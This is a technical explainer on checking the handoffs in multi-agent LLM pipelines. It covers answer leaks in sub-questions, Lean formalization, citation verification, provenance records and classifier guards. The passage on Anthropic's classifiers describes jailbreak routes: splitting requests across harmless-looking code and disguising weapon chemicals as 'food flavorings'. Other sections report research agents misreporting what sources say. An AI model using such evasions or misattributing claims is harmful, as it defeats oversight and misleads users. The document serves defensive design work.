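A sub-question is supposed to narrow the search, so some change in the guesser's probabilities is acceptable. The check should test whether the answerer still has to do its work. For this, the guesser should lack whatever the answerer is meant to use, which means the documents in the bridge pipeline and time to reason in mathematics.

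Labiad and colleagues' hints illustrate the second case. For a problem about drawing colored beads from a bag, one hint is to use a Markov chain, a standard way to model step-by-step random changes. On 1,000 hard problems, their trained hint writer raised the share that a larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%. Better results after a hint therefore don't prove that it leaked the answer. A guesser that has to reply immediately would gain little from "use a Markov chain" but a great deal from the answer itself.

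Some messages don't state the answer but make it easy to work out. In the problem about clubs, there are 50 students, of whom 28 are in one club, 21 in the other and 6 in neither. A message saying that 44 students are in at least one club leaves only a short sum (28 + 21 − 44 = 5). No test can determine whether that is too much help, because it depends on which component is supposed to work out the 44. For logic puzzles, *Reasoning that Travels* at least measures such partial leaks, by recording when each cell of the solution first becomes explicit.

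Sometimes a sub-question has to contain an earlier answer. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that was asked how many children's books the writer of a certain sitcom had written. It first asked who the writer was and got "Tony Robinson", then asked how many children's books Tony Robinson had written. The name is legitimate in the second sub-question because a recorded reply supplied it. A program can enforce this by making the decomposer write a reference, such as "the person in reply 1", which the program replaces with the name. The decomposer then doesn't need to write any name that the user didn't mention.

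A check for leaked answers needs to exempt names that appear in the user's question. In *SteerSearch*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) train search models to cope with users who interrupt them. They use a judge that rejects a sub-question if it reveals the answer, or another name for it, that the original question did not contain. The judge also rejects a sub-question that already points uniquely to the answer. Without the exemption, most comparisons would be impossible. For example, Khot and colleagues used a question about whether an Irish or an Italian group is smaller. The correct answer is the Italian group, so any sub-question about that group's size names the answer, but the user had already named it.

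Khot and colleagues also used two techniques that would work as code checks and need little compute. When their system learned to write sub-questions for a comparison, the vocabulary suggested for each sub-question left out the other item being compared. The system also penalized words that did not appear in the original question. A check based on these techniques would flag the leaky sub-question about the bridges because it contains the word "thirty".

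Counting the words in a sub-question that the user never used would also flag some good sub-questions. For example, to work out how long the services sector took to rebound, the system had to ask when the sector started "to take a dip", a phrase that wasn't in the user's question. A high count of new words is therefore a better reason to run a test that uses more compute than to block the message. Khot and colleagues filtered their training data by checking whether each sub-question produced the expected reply, but this check can't replace a leak test because sub-questions that contain the answer are very likely to pass it.

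### Keeping guessed answers out of formal mathematics

The clearest experiment on preventing leaks concerns the translation of mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a system that writes the formal statement and leaves the proof to another program. The difficulty is that a Lean theorem has to claim something, while many problems only ask. For a problem that asks for n given that 4ⁿ = 64², a translator can write either of these:

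- If 4ⁿ = 64², then n = 6.
- There is exactly one n such that 4ⁿ = 64².

The first contains the answer. That is correct when the translator has received a worked solution, and SAGE has a separate mode for this. Without a solution, the translator has to guess, and Lean accepts both "x = 42" and "x = 43" while the proof is blank. Of the 158 guesses that a single-call translator put into statements that compiled, 73 were false, so any attempt to prove those statements is wasted.

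Hirtz and colleagues compared three translators on 300 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, nearly all of which ask for a value. All used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. The single-call translator leaked in 71.7% of its drafts. Adding an explicit ban on calculating or inserting answers still left 61.0%. The third translator splits the work into four stages:

1. A distiller rewrites the question as a claim, for example that exactly one such n exists.
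2. A preprocessor separates the assumptions from the goal.
3. A formalizer translates these into Lean.
4. A formatter tidies the file without changing its meaning.

The request to find n is gone by the time the formalizer runs, so the formalizer has no question to answer. The leak rates in this table are slightly different because they cover only drafts that compile and translate a question. A draft counts as a success if it compiles and a judge model approves it four times out of four.

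| Translator | Leaks | Successes | Successes without a leak | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 72.6% | 40.0% | 11.3% | 6,300 |
| Single call with a ban | 63.0% | 34.7% | 14.3% | 6,800 |
| Isolated stages | 1.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 18,500 |

The isolated stages used about three times as many tokens, and the success rate fell by 10.3 percentage points. Part of that fall is probably due to the judge, whose instructions include examples that favor filled-in answers. In 72% of the staged drafts it rejected, it objected that the answer was left open. If leaked answers don't count as successes, the isolated stages had the higher success rate, 29.7% against 11.3%, and a repair loop raised their rate to 48.7%.

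Hirtz and colleagues conclude that isolating the stages prevents guessing and that the wording of the prompt does not, but the second claim is too strong. Their distiller's prompt also forbids calculation and gives it something definite to write in place of the answer. A single call that first rewrote the question as a claim might have leaked much less than 63%, but the experiment doesn't include one. Still, a ban alone clearly did little, so a designer would do better to give the decomposer a task whose normal output has no place for the answer.

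Their leak audit is also useful beyond mathematics because it doesn't need the correct answer. A judge model checks whether the problem asks for a value and whether the formal statement contains a concrete one in its place. Any such value counts as a leak, whether or not it is correct. The equivalent rule for the bridge pipeline is that a sub-question may not contain an opening year, an age or an ordering of the bridges unless the user or a recorded reply supplied it.

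Removing the answer from a request can make the request too easy to satisfy. Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers x with x² − 4 = 0, and the translator writes that there is a set containing exactly the solutions. A proving program can give a valid proof by offering "the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0", without finding 2 and −2. Hirtz and colleagues propose requiring an explicit list instead. Similarly, an answerer could respond to a sub-question that doesn't contain the answer by saying that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in the year of its inauguration, so the schema for the reply requires an integer.

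## How can a system check that each claim traces to a source?

A clean sub-question forces the answerer to search, but the writer can still add something that no answerer found. The bridge pipeline's contract forbids this by requiring every claim in the final answer to be supported by a reply. To enforce the rule, a check tests whether each atomic claim (a statement that can be true or false on its own) points to a passage that exists and supports it. As with the answerer's replies, ordinary code can confirm that the passage exists, but judging support usually takes a model.

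The contract checks whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a web page gives the wrong opening year for the Genoa bridge, the contract would accept a claim that repeats the error. It would also reject the true claim that the bridge was concrete if the cited passage only gives the opening date. The check is still useful because a reader can trace the false claim to its page and find the mistake there.

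A passage can support a claim even if the component didn't use it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citation correctness, where the document supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, where the model relied on the document. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees. In the paper's tests, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

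*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats faithfulness as causal, meaning that the answer must depend on the cited source. An engineer can therefore test for it with the same swap that can expose a leaky sub-question. If the engineer changes 1967 to 1957 in the retrieved passage and the answerer still replies "1967", it was probably answering from memory. A reader can verify one message by checking correctness alone, but faithfulness matters more for predicting whether the next citation will be correct, since a component that answers from memory cites correctly only while its memory is right.

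### Checking the writer's paragraph

Suppose the writer produces this final answer:

> The Genoa bridge was concrete and opened in 1967 (source A). The Golden Gate Bridge opened thirty years earlier, in 1937 (sources A and B), so the Genoa bridge was not older.

The passage from source A is "The Genoa viaduct opened in September 1967 and collapsed in August 2018." The passage from source B is "The Golden Gate Bridge opened on May 27, 1937." A check could proceed as follows:

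1. **Split the text into claims.** Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use an ordinary parser that separates a report into sentences and pairs each with its links. This needs no model, but a sentence can contain several claims.
2. **Resolve pronouns and context.** "It was a concrete bridge" becomes "The Genoa bridge that collapsed in 2018 was a concrete bridge". Without the date, a passage about the replacement bridge could appear to support the claim.
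3. **Fetch the cited passages.** Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, take documents from the log of the run, because live pages change or sit behind paywalls. They also discard any cited address that the system never retrieved.
4. **Test entailment.** A verifier model receives the claim with all its cited passages and judges whether the claim follows from them.
5. **Aggregate the verdicts.** The program combines them into a decision about the message or a score for the system.

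The entailment test has to check the details of a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails the test.

| Claim | Cited passages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
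| The Genoa bridge opened in 1967 | A | Supported |
| The Genoa bridge was a concrete bridge | A | Unsupported, since A gives only dates |
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened thirty years earlier, in 1937 | A and B | Supported by A and B together |

The last sentence of the answer isn't in the table. The judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, doesn't require citations for transitions or for summaries of claims already cited. A factual claim that needs a citation but lacks one scores zero.

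Two measures summarize the result:

citation recall = claims that their cited passages fully support ÷ claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support at least part of their claim ÷ all citations

Two of the three claims have full support, so recall is 67%. The paragraph has four citations, counting A and B separately in the third sentence. Only the citation for "concrete" supports nothing, so precision is 75%.

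Recall and precision both depend on how the splitter divides the text into claims. The third sentence contains two claims, the year 1937 and the gap of thirty years. If the splitter separates them and attaches both citations to each, recall rises to 3/4, but precision falls to 4/6 because source A contributes nothing to the claim about 1937. Both scores also depend on how the verifier receives the passages. If it tests A and B one at a time, neither supports the claim about thirty years, and recall without the split drops to 1/3.

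If a contract requires support for every claim, a paragraph with one unsupported claim fails, however high its recall. Scores such as recall are more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether to send a message. They also don't measure whether the writer left out evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, therefore lists omission as a separate condition, alongside the presence of a citation, the relevance of its source, support and contradiction.

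### How accurate are claim verifiers?

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists the early methods. In 2023, the AIS ("attributable to identified sources") framework formalized what it means for a source to support a statement. The same year, ALCE introduced citation recall and precision scored by an entailment model, and FActScore split long answers into atomic facts. MiniCheck followed in 2024 and, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at checking a claim against a document.

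The main public test is now LLM-AggreFact, with 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. As of November 15, 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from the model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's own system also scored 79.5%. They sell the system, but froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

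Their system asks two "decision models", which return a probability instead of text, about each part of a claim. It adds a general-purpose frontier model unless the first two confidently find support. It counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination and its parts made different mistakes:

| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
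|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Suppose a writer makes 100 claims, of which 90 have support. At GauntletScore's rates, the check would wrongly reject about 16 of the 90 and catch about 8 of the other 10. Only a third of the rejected claims would be unsupported. Among the claims that pass, about 3% would be unsupported, down from 10%. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does. On the full test, the two decision models settled a fifth of the claims without the frontier model, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct, so easy claims need little compute.

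The average also hides large differences between datasets. GauntletScore reached 91% on REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps, but 60% on ExpertQA, where the other leading systems did no better. On summaries of full news articles, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while decision model A caught 21. Several of its gains came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolates a single wrong detail. This is a good reason to split a message before testing it.

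Some of the apparent errors may be problems with the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the older model o3-mini scored 84.4 on ExpertQA claims, far above the current leaders' 60%. Differences in scoring or in the selection of claims could explain much of that gap. But Onweller and colleagues cite the same study as finding that ambiguous labels substantially change how verifiers rank.

Claims with conflicting evidence are especially difficult to check. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an agent that labels evidence as supporting, contradicting, missing or mixed. The agent was correct on 85% of claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but on only 59% in CLIMATE-FEVER, which covers climate change. It identified 44 of the 192 claims with mixed evidence. A verifier that can output only "supported" or "unsupported" cannot report such a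 conflict.

Verifiers may also be least accurate on the claims that matter most. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, labeled 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. In the bridge paragraph, an error about the thirty years would reverse the answer, while an error about concrete would do little damage. A designer should measure accuracy separately for the claims that decide the outcome.

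Tests with planted errors overstate how well verifiers catch unsupported claims. Leung and colleagues took a report on 25 topics and added mistakes, such as wrong dates and reversed causes. Eight models rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of mistake. On LLM-AggreFact, a decision model misses about a third of unsupported claims. The mistakes models make on their own are probably subtler than planted ones.

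In the same experiment, the models also rejected 18–47% of the citations that supported their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but their scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable. The test used a single report, and two of the eight models had helped to produce its labels. The results still suggest that teams should measure a verifier's two error rates on their own messages before paying for a larger model.

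### How often do research agents cite correctly?

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations, so they are the closest large-scale equivalent of the bridge pipeline. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the share of citations where the page supported the claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A check that only tests whether links work would have missed most of the unsupported claims.

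These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The evaluation tests each citation separately, so a claim that combines two sources can fail on both. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the citation may belong only to the last one.

Citations got worse when models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two-call figures are uncertain because those reports probably contain few citations, but both models' shares also fell between 10 and 150 calls. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models still found suitable pages but misreported what they said more often.

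Other studies report very different numbers, partly because they measure different things. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) measures citation accuracy, the share of citations whose page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that results on this benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search engine Perplexity.

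Hirsch and colleagues measured recall instead, which also penalizes claims without citations. On 20 DeepResearch Bench questions, three top-ranked open-source systems scored 58.7% (Nvidia's AI-Q), 28.5% (MS-Agent) and 7.1% (TrajectoryKit). TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small open model and typically erred by attaching an invented statistic to a real source.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, but the problem persists. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarize a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

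### What several handoffs do to a claim

A final report is often a summary of notes that are themselves summaries. To find where a citation goes wrong, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output only with the inputs that the agent received. This works well as a contract on a handoff, because the verifier needs to read a few notes and not hundreds of pages. They distinguish four errors, which could look like this in the bridge pipeline:

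- **Hallucination:** The writer calls the bridge concrete, although no reply mentions the material.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** The writer takes a year from a reply that has no passage.
- **Uncited output:** The reply has a passage, but the writer drops the reference to it.
- **Insufficient citations:** The writer cites source A for the thirty years and leaves out source B.

In AI-Q, only 3.8% of snippets copied from a single page were wrong, but 70.8% of sampled sentences had errors in the notes that its researcher agent wrote from several pages. The orchestrator, which writes the final report, made errors in 30.9% of sentences, yet it introduced 84.7% of the errors in that report. Seven in ten of those were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. The method's verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

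Hedges are easy to lose, as the simulated approvals in Sun and colleagues' experiment showed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to paraphrase single sentences and had another model compare how certain the two versions sounded. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

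When five models rewrote scientific findings as news, they changed the certainty in 64.3% of cases. Telling them to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty reduced this to 41.9%. The instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common, but this doesn't help a reader who receives one distorted sentence.

A later component can't reconstruct what an earlier one removed. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed stories through 100 AI rewrites, which kept names and places but dropped hedges, quotes and qualifications. A final request to prepare the text for a human reader recovered almost none of what was lost. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models that had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared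 when each summary drew on the original record.

Handoffs can also make one source look like several. Suppose four websites copy the Genoa bridge's opening year from a forum post whose author was guessing. A summary that says "several sources agree on 1967" would sound well supported. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 fictional cases of this kind. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96% of them, whereas GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The two stronger models also accepted more than 90% of comparable claims with independent sources, so general caution doesn't explain their results.

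A summary can obscure weak sourcing even when the model that wrote it can detect the problem. GPT-4o identified the weak sourcing in 97 of the 100 cases when asked directly. But when it wrote an ordinary summary and then answered from that summary alone, it classified the claim as established in 76 cases. Adding its assessment of the sources to the summary as a separate field reduced this to 3 cases.

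### Passing the source with the claim

The remedy is to send each claim with a record of where it came from. In the bridge pipeline, an answerer's message to the writer could contain this:

```json
{
  "claim": "The Genoa bridge that collapsed in 2018 opened in 1967",
  "status": "supported",
  "source": "doc-07",
  "passage": "sentence-12",
  "independent_sources": 1
}
```

The program copies the original sentence by its number, so the writer also receives any hedge it contains. Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to their record because their first version could not describe a case where other pages repeat a single reliable source.

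Code can check that such a record survives a handoff. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts a message as complete only if it passes five checks. The message must be valid JSON with a non-empty claim, and it must keep the support status, source and evidence that the agent received. Its list of earlier steps must also match its place in the chain. The checks don't retest whether the evidence supports the claim, so an early mistake would pass through unchanged.

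Jiao and colleagues measured how much depends on that first judgment. With correct records, four inexpensive models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. When a weaker model wrote wrong records, the same models repeated the mistake in 159 of 164 cases. A fixed English sentence worked as well as JSON, so the benefit comes from passing on the decision unchanged. All the cases were synthetic, and each handoff carried only one claim.

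An identifier is less secure than a data label that an interpreter attaches, because the model chooses which identifier to write. The program should accept only identifiers of passages that the system retrieved, and those identifiers have to refer to the original documents. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of another agent's notes, which are useless to a reader.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes to AI-Q. Replacing the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages they cited raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much and raised precision to 91.0%. The gains in recall could be due to chance, since there were 50 questions and the standard errors were about four points. The gain in precision from the snippets is more convincing, and it fits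 the finding that snippets were the most reliable material in the system.

### A system that only uses approved claims

A stricter design approves the claims before anyone asks a question. In July 2026, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, described an assistant that answers investors' questions about companies in five Korean corporate groups. Its code decides which facts a model may use:

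1. A manifest registers each permitted source, with its address, company and rules of use.
2. An evidence record stores a fingerprint of the file and, where possible, the page or line.
3. The system extracts candidate claims from the evidence.
4. A candidate that passes the promotion rules becomes an approved claim, tied to its source and to one company.

One approved claim gives Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue as 300.9 trillion won and its operating income as 32.7 trillion won. When a user asks about the company's margins, the program selects this claim and a model phrases the answer. If the answer breaks the output rules, the program replaces it with one from a fixed template. The system also keeps summary pages in a wiki, but uses them only as background because summarizing can lose facts.

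Ahn and Kim tested the system with 113 approved claims and 30 prepared questions. All 109 expected references led to an approved claim, and the checks caught all seven faults that the researchers introduced. These results show that the system works as designed, but not that it would find the right evidence for a new question, because each prepared question came with the list of claims to use and the system filled in a template to write the answers.

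In a further 270 runs, three hosted models phrased the answers, and every run passed the checks that the code enforces. The models made mistakes, but the system caught and recorded them. Ahn and Kim also compared ways of enforcing the rules. Prompts alone let through investment recommendations and internal data. The system and an external filter both blocked these, but the system gave useful answers in all 120 cases and the filter in only 88.

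That comparison is good evidence for enforcing rules in code, but none of the violations it counted involved sourcing. The checks on the final text look for internal data, broken links and forbidden phrasing. They don't test whether a sentence follows from its approved claim, so a model could write that revenue fell when the approved claim is that it rose. Ahn and Kim acknowledge that they did not test whether the approved claims were correct. The design moves the hardest judgment to the approval step, when there is more time and a person can review it. This is feasible for 113 claims, but a system that searches the open web has to make the same judgment while it runs.

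## How far can a classifier or a second model be trusted as the checker?

A checker must be able to interpret text to decide whether a passage supports a claim or whether a question presupposes its answer. A classifier guard is a model trained on labeled messages to return a score. A verifier model is a language model that reads a contract written in ordinary language and returns a verdict with reasons. The best verifiers now match human labels about as often as one careful person does. But when violations are rare, many of the violations they flag are false alarms, and a second checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

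### How each is built and what it costs

To build a guard for the bridge pipeline's sub-questions, an engineer would collect thousands of clean and leaky examples, train a small model to tell them apart, and choose a score above which the program blocks a message. A verifier takes only minutes to set up, because the engineer just writes the rule into a prompt: "A sub-question must not state or presuppose an opening year, an age or which bridge is older." The verifier can also give reasons that help the decomposer rewrite a bad sub-question. If the contract changes, the engineer can update the verifier by editing a sentence, but has to collect new examples and train the guard again.

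The guard is cheaper to run than a verifier. It also outputs a score, so an engineer can make it stricter by lowering the threshold. A verifier's strictness depends on the wording of its prompt, which is much harder to adjust finely.

Decision models, which GauntletScore used to check claims, combine features of both, since they read a written criterion but return only probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two of them with three language models from their vendors' cheaper tiers on 5,003 judgments. The totals for one decision model, Jev, and the three language models work out as follows:

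| Checker | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Time for all 5,003 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.013 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.83 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.10 | 16 minutes |

Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another 4, so a decision model is often good enough for short messages.

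Another option that takes little compute is to have the model that wrote the message check it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, telling it to judge whether the conversation involves a harmful request. The model has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

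### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has documented in unusual detail a guard that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" is a list of rules that separate permitted from forbidden content. Anthropic generates synthetic conversations from these rules and fine-tunes a small language model to label them. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

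*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original guard, which judged prompts and replies separately. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking pieces of code, or have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A disguised reply looked innocent on its own, so the guard's successors check each reply together with its prompt. A guard for sub-questions likewise needs to see the user's question, because "1937" is a leak only if the user didn't supply it.

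The latest design works in three steps:

1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, scores the reply token by token. It reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. In a month-long trial on production traffic, this happened for about 5.5% of it.
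3. The program combines the two scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to block the exchange.

The probe can be set to flag readily because a flag only leads to a second check. For the earlier designs, the team chose thresholds at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Design | Relative compute cost | Serious breaks per 100,000 attacks | Production traffic refused |
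|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The 0.050% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false refusal rate can't be higher. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

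The latest design's savings are clear, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. Hired attackers found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. A team that calls a hosted model can't read its activations, so it can't build the probe, but it can still put a small classifier in front of a larger one.

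The choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the guard also blocks requests that are probably harmless, and says this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Just over five weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the constitution to spell out harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that the guard diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better-written contract can reduce both. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but gives no figure for how many it misses.

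### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose that 2% of messages break a contract, and a check catches 95% of violations but also flags 2% of clean messages. Of 1,000 messages, 20 are violations, and the check catches 19 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 980 clean ones, so half of its alarms are wrong. In general:

share of alarms that are right = v × c ÷ (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

Here v is the share of messages that break the contract, c is the share of those violations that the check catches, and f is the share of clean messages that it flags.

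A pass is much more informative than an alarm. Only one violation remains among the 961 messages that pass, or 0.1%, down from 2%.

As the pipeline improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If a better decomposer cuts violations to 0.2%, the same check yields about 2 correct alarms and 20 false ones per 1,000 messages. An engineer who tuned the check on the old decomposer would now see more than nine false alarms in every ten.

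False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each check flags 2% of clean messages, a clean run with eight checked handoffs has a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of at least one false alarm. If each check flags 5%, the chance is 34%. Both figures assume independence, so they are too high if the same runs tend to set off several checks. To keep the chance at 1%, each check can flag only about 0.13% of clean messages.

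Anthropic's guard meets that standard, but its task is probably easier in one respect, because requests about weapons look very different from most traffic, while a leaky sub-question can differ from a clean one by two words.

### How well verifiers agree with people

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 written conditions. Each condition applied to a research report or to the record of a coding agent's work, and people had labeled whether it was met. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% on reports, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 89.4% on coding records, from GPT-5.4. Measured against the final labels, the human labelers averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records, so the best models were about as reliable as a human labeler.

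Newer models may do better. But Peng and colleagues removed conditions that were too vague to label, and real contracts may contain such conditions.

The models made two main types of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes they added requirements that the condition didn't contain. In a simplified example of the first type, the condition is that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to disclose a password but quotes the hidden rule that forbids it, and the verifier passes the reply because the assistant refused.

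Prompt wording made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues repeated part of the test with a stricter prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction, the score of Qwen3.5-27B on coding records rose by 11.8 points and that of Kimi K2.6 fell by 9.2. Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models tested, although the paper concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. With only about 170 coding records, some of these changes are probably noise, but a designer should still test a verifier with the exact prompt it will use.

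Combining conditions in one call to save money can also reduce accuracy. When one call covered four or five conditions, every model lost accuracy on coding records, often by more than ten points. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but three to five votes gave most of the benefit. Repetition averages out random variation but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

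Verifiers can do much worse at rating on a scale than at answering yes or no. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the language models matched human verdicts on 70–80% of yes-or-no criteria. For essays by language learners, they chose the same level as the human raters only 14–30% of the time, compared with 51% for an individual rater. The models were usually too strict. One possible reason is that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, although Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, also reached 51% from the same text. It is safest to write down any convention that a contract relies on.

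### Models that check their own work

It is convenient to verify a decomposer's output with the same model, but several studies have found that models favor their own output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often prefer solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training for reasoning can strengthen this preference. Filtering a model's answers with the same model barely improved accuracy on any task. A verifier from a different model family often worked better.

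This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers. For tasks without checkable answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used other models' ratings as the reference and found that a judge's response style and training data both affect the bias. Those reference models may also be biased, so the evidence from checkable tasks is stronger.

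### Why a second checker adds less than it seems to

Using a checker from a different model family reduces self-preference, but it doesn't make the models' errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if the errors had been independent, but it was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model.

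The effect on a contract is easy to calculate. If each of two checkers misses a share m of violations and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 5% and independent errors, this is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.56, it is 2.9%, almost twelve times as much. The next table applies this to the 1,000 messages above, assuming that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

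| | One checker | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block if either flags the message** | | | |
| Violations missed | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 20 | 39 | 28 |
| **Block only if both flag it** | | | |
| Violations missed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0.4 | 11 |

With the measured correlation between errors, requiring both flags leaves 11 false alarms, which is more than a third of all alarms. If errors were independent, almost no false alarms would remain.

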